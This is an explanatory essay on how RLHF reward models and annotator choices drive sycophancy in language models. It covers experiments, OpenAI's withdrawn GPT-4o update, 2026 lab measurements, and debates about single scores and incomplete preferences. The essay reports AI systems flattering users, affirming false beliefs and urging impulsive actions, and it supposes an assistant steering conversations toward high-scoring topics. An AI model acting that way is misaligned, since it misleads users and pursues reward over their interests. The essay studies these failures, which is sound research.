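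In another test, the researchers wrote prompts that stated 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher in 45% of the hardest cases. The model scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. The agreeing responses were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates.

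These choices don't show whether the crowdworkers took a shortcut or believed the false response, and the same is true of the errors that people missed in assertive answers.

Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning against the same model made it more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

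### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a given score makes agreement with a false belief more common. In an idealised version of training with a drift penalty, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of training, which rises as the drift penalty gets weaker. Agreement becomes more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for corrections. When β is small, this happens if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections.

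As β grows, training can switch from reducing agreement to increasing it. Suppose the original model corrects a user half the time, with a score of 0. It agrees persuasively 40% of the time, with a score of 0.4, and clumsily 10% of the time, with a score of −2.9. Agreeing responses then average −0.26, which is lower than the score for corrections. With β at 0.1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 49.6%. With β at 5 and the same scores, the clumsy responses almost disappear and agreement rises to 86%.

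Shapira and colleagues also prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average score whenever annotators favour them over corrections, measured by average log-odds. If the model fits badly, the theorem guarantees this only when the annotators' bias towards agreement is large enough. With an average error of 13 percentage points, as for the earlier annotator with two rules, and choice rates between 10% and 90%, the bias would have to match an 81% win rate for agreement. A smaller bias could still produce a sycophantic score, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

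Shapira and colleagues tested how often existing reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N responses, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The difference in average scores therefore predicted whether optimisation would increase agreement. The experiment didn't examine the human choices behind these reward models, so it can't show that annotators caused the bias.

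They derive a remedy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β at 5, a penalty of about 0.36 brings agreement back to 50%. The remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they haven't tested the smallest sufficient penalty in actual training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

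OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

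A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points lower. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

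Thumbs data also differ from most of the comparisons discussed so far, because users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse. A user who holds a misconception may reward an answer for agreeing with it, whereas an independent annotator may not share the misconception.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Offline tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It adds that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is a reason to offer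 different personalities, but it doesn't explain this failure well, because the update encouraged behaviour that could harm even the users who liked it.

### Measuring and training against sycophancy in 2026

By 2026, the big AI laboratories were testing directly for sycophancy or related problems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It marked 9% of the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

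Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the patterns that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. This replaces the annotator's overall preference with a judgment against stated criteria, though Anthropic doesn't describe how it weighs these grades against other training signals.

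The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and choosing cases this way can make a newer model look better than it is. Anthropic also notes that much else changed between the models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some similar tests. One uses long conversations with simulated users to check, among other things, whether the model encourages emotional reliance. Another uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and checks whether the new model makes any error or repeats the flagged one. User feedback is safer as a source of tests than as a reward, because it helps find failures without training the model to please the users who reported them.

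Most of these measures rely on AI graders or fixed rules. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews five ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that none examined how people perceive the responses. A reply that a grader marks as flattery might strike the user as ordinary politeness.

Reducing one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several misleading features, correcting for one can shift training pressure onto the others. Developers therefore also need to watch for the opposite failure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was markedly lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, with a qualification about "wet blanket" responses.

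### Telling the explanations apart

Raters' shortcuts, the single score and too much optimisation could each produce a sycophantic model. They predict different results if researchers look at the annotators' choices, the reward model's scores and the trained model separately:

| Main cause | Annotators' direct choices | Average scores | As training gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' shortcuts | Favour agreement | Favour agreement | Agreement rises from the start |
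| Single score | Favour correction | Favour agreement | Agreement rises from the start |
| Too much optimisation | Favour correction | Favour correction | Agreement falls or holds steady, then rises |

The annotator with two rules shows how a single score alone could lead training to favour agreement. That annotator usually picked response Y, but response Z got a higher score because the numbers of comparisons were uneven. If Y corrects the user and Z agrees, training would favour agreement even though the annotator usually chose the correction. A developer could detect this by using the same data to fit a model that compares two responses directly. If that model favours Y and the single score favours Z, the problem comes from using a single score.

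If annotators favour responses that agree with the user, researchers still have to find out whether the annotators are taking a shortcut. They could give some annotators a reliable fact-check and compare their choices with those of annotators who don't get one. If the fact-check removes the preference for agreement, the preference was probably due to missed errors or a shortcut. If the preference remains, some annotators may value support over correction, and the question is then what a chatbot should do. Checking whether annotators agree with each other isn't enough, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias them all in the same direction.

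To test for too much optimisation, a developer can keep the reward model fixed, vary the strength of training, and have people with access to the facts judge the results. Too much optimisation is the only one of the three problems that stopping training earlier would solve.

The evidence so far points to more than one cause. Sharma and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement in human choices, and Shapira and colleagues found reward models that score agreement higher on a large minority of prompts. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to the comparison itself, arguing that reducing a rich judgment to "which is better?" leaves agreement as a stand-in for quality and that more data can't fix this. The paper offers no experiment to separate that explanation from biased raters, and a comparison between a true and a false answer loses nothing important if the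 annotator knows which is true.

Some sycophancy may not come from preference scores. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but appeared in every post-trained version. Post-training often begins by teaching the model to imitate example answers, before any reward model is involved. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training five models only to imitate warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

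OpenAI's account of GPT-4o best fits a change in the mix of reward signals, but the company hasn't published the experiments that would confirm this. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and with different weights on it, would show how much that signal mattered. Asking users to judge the same answers again a few weeks later, once they knew how the advice had turned out, would show whether a thumbs-up reflected what they wanted or only how the answer felt at the time.

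## Does a poor account of choice misrepresent what people want?

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer can be an accurate record of what a user chose and a poor guide to what the user wants. Arguments against single-score reward models often skip this difference. Written out, the usual argument has four steps:

1. People choose between responses by several strategies.
2. A single score cannot represent choices made by several strategies.
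3. Training makes the language model pursue the score.
4. Therefore, the trained model pursues something other than what people want.

### Testing the steps

"Several strategies" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it only means that people care about several criteria, step 1 is plainly true but step 2 is false, because criteria with fixed weights can be combined into a single score. Step 2 is true of annotators whose choices form cycles, and of many who switch rules for reasons that can't be inferred from the prompt. But if that is the meaning, step 1 needs evidence that annotators often choose this way. Some people choose this way between gambles, but nobody has measured how often annotators do so between chatbot responses.

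| How people choose | Can a single score match their choices? |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with Bradley-Terry noise | Yes |
| A threshold, or one criterion first, without mistakes | Yes, though it may be hard to learn |
| A different scoring rule for each kind of prompt | Yes, because the model reads the prompt |
| Different rules for reasons outside the prompt | Often the majority choice, but usually not the win rates |
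| Tallying, or ignoring small differences | Not when the choices form a cycle |

Step 3 is roughly right, but how strongly a language model optimizes for the score depends on the strength of training and the other reward signals developers mix in.

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if people's choices also show what they want. The annotator described earlier picks longer answers because they treat length as a sign of effort. A score that counts words fits every choice, so step 2 is false here. But the trained model pads its answers, so the conclusion is still true.

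A model can also fit people's choices imperfectly and still rank responses the way they want. Suppose annotators want accuracy and check it in 70% of comparisons. In the rest, they are tired and pick the response on the left, which is the more accurate one half the time. The more accurate response then wins 85% of the time in every pair. Bradley-Terry scores can't match these rates for three responses, as with the accuracy-first annotator who slips one time in ten. But if each pair is equally common, the scores still rank the responses correctly, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring response gets the most accurate one, as the annotators wanted.

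### How people choose and what they value

Lambert mentions that some economists think people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user can enjoy flattery but wish they didn't. The shortcuts people use to make decisions raise a similar problem, since people would reject some of them and defend others.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a medicine and picks the one that cites a journal article, taking the citation as proof. The article doesn't exist, and the annotator would pick the other answer if someone pointed this out, so the shortcut led to an error. A reward model that learns from the original choice will favour invented citations.

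Another annotator has five minutes to compare two long summaries of a company's accounts. They check the four figures they know how to verify and pick the summary that gets more of them right. With an hour, they would read everything. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend modelling such shortcuts as resource-rational, meaning a sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. It could treat this annotator's choice as good evidence about the four figures and weak evidence about everything else.

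Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it narrows the range of decision procedures a learner has to consider. This relies on the premise that people are roughly sensible, one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought any solution would need.

A rule that ignores information can also express a value. An annotator might reject any answer that tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, however well written it is. The annotator ignores style because they refuse to trade safety for it, not to save effort, so more time wouldn't change the choice. If a learner treated this refusal as a shortcut and gave safety too little weight, good writing could offset the danger in its scores.

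A developer could tell these cases apart by giving annotators the missing facts, more time and a description of the rule that fits their choices, then asking them again. The annotator who trusted the citation would reverse their choice. The one who checked four figures would read more and might often reach the same answer. The one who put safety first would keep both the answer and the rule. The test is imperfect because reflection can change what people value as well as reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

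### Values without a common scale

Even with time and information, a person may be unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and they call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

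A small improvement to one option distinguishes a tie from an inability to compare the options. In an example from the philosopher Seamus Bradley, someone is choosing between a scuba trip and a safari. If the two were exactly equal, adding $50 to the scuba trip would make it the better option. If the person can't compare them, they may still rank neither above the other, even though scuba with $50 is better than scuba without it.

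Suppose a person has no preference between scuba and a safari, and still has none when $50 is added to scuba. No single score can represent this. Scuba with $50 has to score higher than scuba alone, so if scuba and the safari have equal scores, scuba with $50 scores higher than the safari, which implies a preference the person doesn't have. If scuba and the safari have unequal scores, the scores imply a preference even without the money.

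Two scores can represent this pattern of preferences. Suppose the trips differ on two values that the person can't weigh against each other. Scuba scores 8 and 3, the safari scores 4 and 7, and $50 adds half a point to each score. If the person prefers an option only when it is better on both values, they prefer scuba with $50 (8.5 and 3.5) to scuba alone, but not to the safari.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. How much this matters for chatbot responses depends on how often annotators can't rank the responses they compare. Forced choices can't show this unless annotators can also report conflict, as in Flanigan and Si's model.

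As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people decide in three stages. They first evaluate the options separately on each value, such as honesty or kindness. Then they weigh the values against each other as far as they can in that context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they act on whatever ranking they have. Two annotators comparing letters of condolence might agree about which is more honest and which is kinder, and differ only in how they weigh honesty against kindness. The proposal fits the evidence that people's weights change with the situation, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't test it against simpler models.

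They accept single scores in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. Most annotation is also narrow, such as judging which response follows the instructions better.

The difficulty grows when a system pursues the score across many contexts. An assistant that tries to maximize its total score over months has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that score well. Suppose its answers average 9 on trivia questions and 6 on tax returns. It would score higher by moving the conversation to trivia, although nothing in the training data shows that trivia is worth more. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

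### The engineering case for several rewards

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums exclude some reasonable compromises between objectives.

Suppose a system can behave in three ways, scoring 10 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, 5 for both, or 1 for safety and 10 for helpfulness. With equal weights, the totals are 11, 10 and 11. Any other weights give one of the extremes a bigger lead, so the balanced behaviour never comes first. It does come first if the score is the lower of the two marks, as in *MINT*. For single responses, then, the example counts against weighted sums but not against other single scores. Nor does the claim that no scalar can represent a lexicographic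 ordering rule out single scores here, because it holds on continuous scales but not for a finite set of texts.

The objection is stronger for an agent that takes many steps. Suppose the agent scores 10 for safety and 0 for helpfulness on one step, then 0 and 10 on the next. Its totals are balanced at 10 each. But if its reward after each step is the lower of the two scores, it gets 0 both times. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards from separate steps, so the agent's total reward would be 0 despite the balance.

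Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards are more useful to the people in charge. If priorities change, a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately, while one that has learned only from total rewards has to learn again. After an accident, investigators can see which objectives the system sacrificed for which others.

In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system tracks objectives separately, it can detect that the right trade-off is uncertain, then call a person or shut down safely. These abilities are good reasons to keep separate scores, as ArmoRM does. But if the parrot flies straight at the production line, there is no time to ask a person, and the system has to act on some trade-off.

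### Does acting require a complete ranking?

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that people can choose sensibly without ranking all their options. This counts against a defender of single scores who might say that a chatbot needs a ranking of the possible responses because it has to write something. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might pick one arbitrarily, even though an extra dollar with the egg wouldn't have made it the better choice. To act sensibly, a person only has to avoid any option that is worse than another available one. In Bradley's example, if both trips are available with and without the $50, the person can choose either trip with the money but neither without it.

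A language model could handle a gap in a user's preferences by varying its responses or asking them. With strong enough training on a single score, it would give one response almost every time, even if that response scored only slightly higher than the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a model could steer people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference between them.

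Cycles are harder to defend because whichever option a person picks, they prefer another one in the cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The academic starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract again and $60 less.

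An academic who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this by paying for the assistant post and then stopping. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that the dean first offers to settle on the full professorship for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and after another refusal, the assistant post. An academic who refuses all three offers ends up with the full professorship for free.

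The academic reasons backwards from the last stage, where they would take the assistant post over the full professorship. At the middle stage, they would therefore take the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post. So they are now choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. They prefer the full professorship by more than $20, so they pay $20 for a post they could have kept without paying.

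This is a good reason to give up a cycle, but it doesn't settle which preference in it to drop. Bradley-Terry training turns a cycle into a ranking that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. An annotator who saw the inconsistency might resolve it differently.

Money-pump arguments are weaker against incomplete preferences. Someone who can't compare the egg with the album might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back. Their preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. They can avoid the loss by following Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing an option worse than one they already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires people to act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and people know the offers in advance and plan ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal rule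 with the same aim.

Gustafsson also defends completeness, arguing that a choice should depend only on what a person can still get. The egg they gave up should then have no bearing on what they choose next. This principle is sensible for money already spent, but less convincing when remembering a refused offer has no downside and prevents a certain loss. Money pumps therefore give developers a better reason to avoid cycles than to rank everything on one scale.

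### A score as a deliberate summary

A score can be useful without reproducing the reasoning behind a judgment. A teacher's mark of 72 out of 100 doesn't describe how the teacher reached it, and linear models predict expert judgments well even when the experts decide in other ways. If a developer chooses the weights openly, the absence of the annotators' strategies from the score is not a serious objection.

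In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the score is still a summary, but nobody decides what it should emphasise. The weight it gives accuracy relative to brevity depends partly on which pairs the dataset happens to contain, as with the two-rule annotator whose fitted ranking of Y and Z was reversed.

Richer models have a different weakness in that they can copy annotators' mistakes more faithfully. Suppose an annotator checks the facts in 60% of comparisons and picks the longer response in the rest. When the accurate response is shorter, the annotator picks it 60% of the time. A single score trained on such pairs ranks the accurate response first, so a developer who always takes the highest score gets it every time. A mixture model could recover both rules, but a system that then followed each rule as often as the annotator did would give the longer, inaccurate response 40% of the time.

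If the annotator checks the facts in only 40% of comparisons, the single score is now higher for the inaccurate response. A developer with a mixture model could discard the length rule and keep the accuracy rule. But someone has to judge that the length rule is the mistake, because fitting the choices more closely can't show which rule is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn that optimising harder against unstable answers only fits the model more tightly to measurement error.

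### What the labels are for

Who should make that judgment depends on why the developer collected the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who can't judge every case themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022. Its researchers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally turned away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator's strategy matters here only if it leads to a different answer from the designers' own. The designers can overrule any choice, and they can use a single score if they want to judge that way. The objection is therefore weak in this case, although designers can be as inconsistent as anyone else.

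Under *evidence*, designers use annotators' judgments to find something out, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A shortcut is a problem because it makes those judgments less reliable. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time. If a confident tone lowers each annotator's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 43% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further. Checking the facts would help more than a preference model that represents the shortcut perfectly.

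The evidence can also be about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A 60–40 split is then a finding, and Coyne recommends recording the percentage instead of only the majority's answer. One number can represent the percentage, but it can't show whether the 40% are a lasting minority or people who keep changing their minds.

Under *authority*, annotators settle a question because of who they are, like a small legislature drawn at random from the population. They might decide how a chatbot should handle a political controversy. Even when legislators vote for poor reasons, as they sometimes do, a clerk who changed the count to match what they should have wanted would be overstepping. Similarly, if a representative group picks response Y over Z 66% of the time and the fitted score ranks Z higher, the developer has overruled the people who were supposed to decide.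 The objection to single scores is strongest here, because misrepresenting the choices is wrong whatever strategies produced them. However, the annotators have this authority only if they are representative and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. Coyne notes that few datasets come from suitably representative groups.

Unclear instructions can mix these roles. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or community standards. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that even "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. An annotator who read the question differently from one pair to the next would appear to switch strategies. In that case, clearer instructions might help more than a richer preference model.

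Coyne recommends handling each quality separately, with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining labels. For example, designers might decide the chatbot's tone themselves, while a representative group decides on political controversies. Someone still has to weigh the qualities against each other, but Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting.

### If there is no stable preference

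The argument also assumes that people want something before anyone asks them. If annotators construct their preferences while answering, they had no particular preference beforehand for a score to misrepresent. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times. On several issues, many gave answers that were close to random.

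Constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues think that training on such choices can be defensible if they vary because the person weighs different legitimate considerations. They object when there is no underlying preference, or when the choices follow irrelevant features such as wording or order. A person who always picks the first response shown would also choose A 75% of the time if A came first in three out of four comparisons. Showing each response first equally often would lower this person's rate to 50%, while a weak preference that didn't depend on order would stay at 75%.

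People's values may also be steadier than the choices they construct from them. An annotator who cares about honesty and kindness might prefer the franker letter of condolence on Monday and the gentler one on Thursday, without caring less about either value. A developer could try to learn those values even if the annotator's ranking of the letters keeps changing. That would require the values to be stable and people to be able to report them, but in the PRISM data, stated priorities were at best modestly related to ratings. If the annotator's values are unsettled too, a reward model trained on forced choices will favour one kind of letter before the annotator has decided which is better. A chatbot could instead write both letters and let the user choose.
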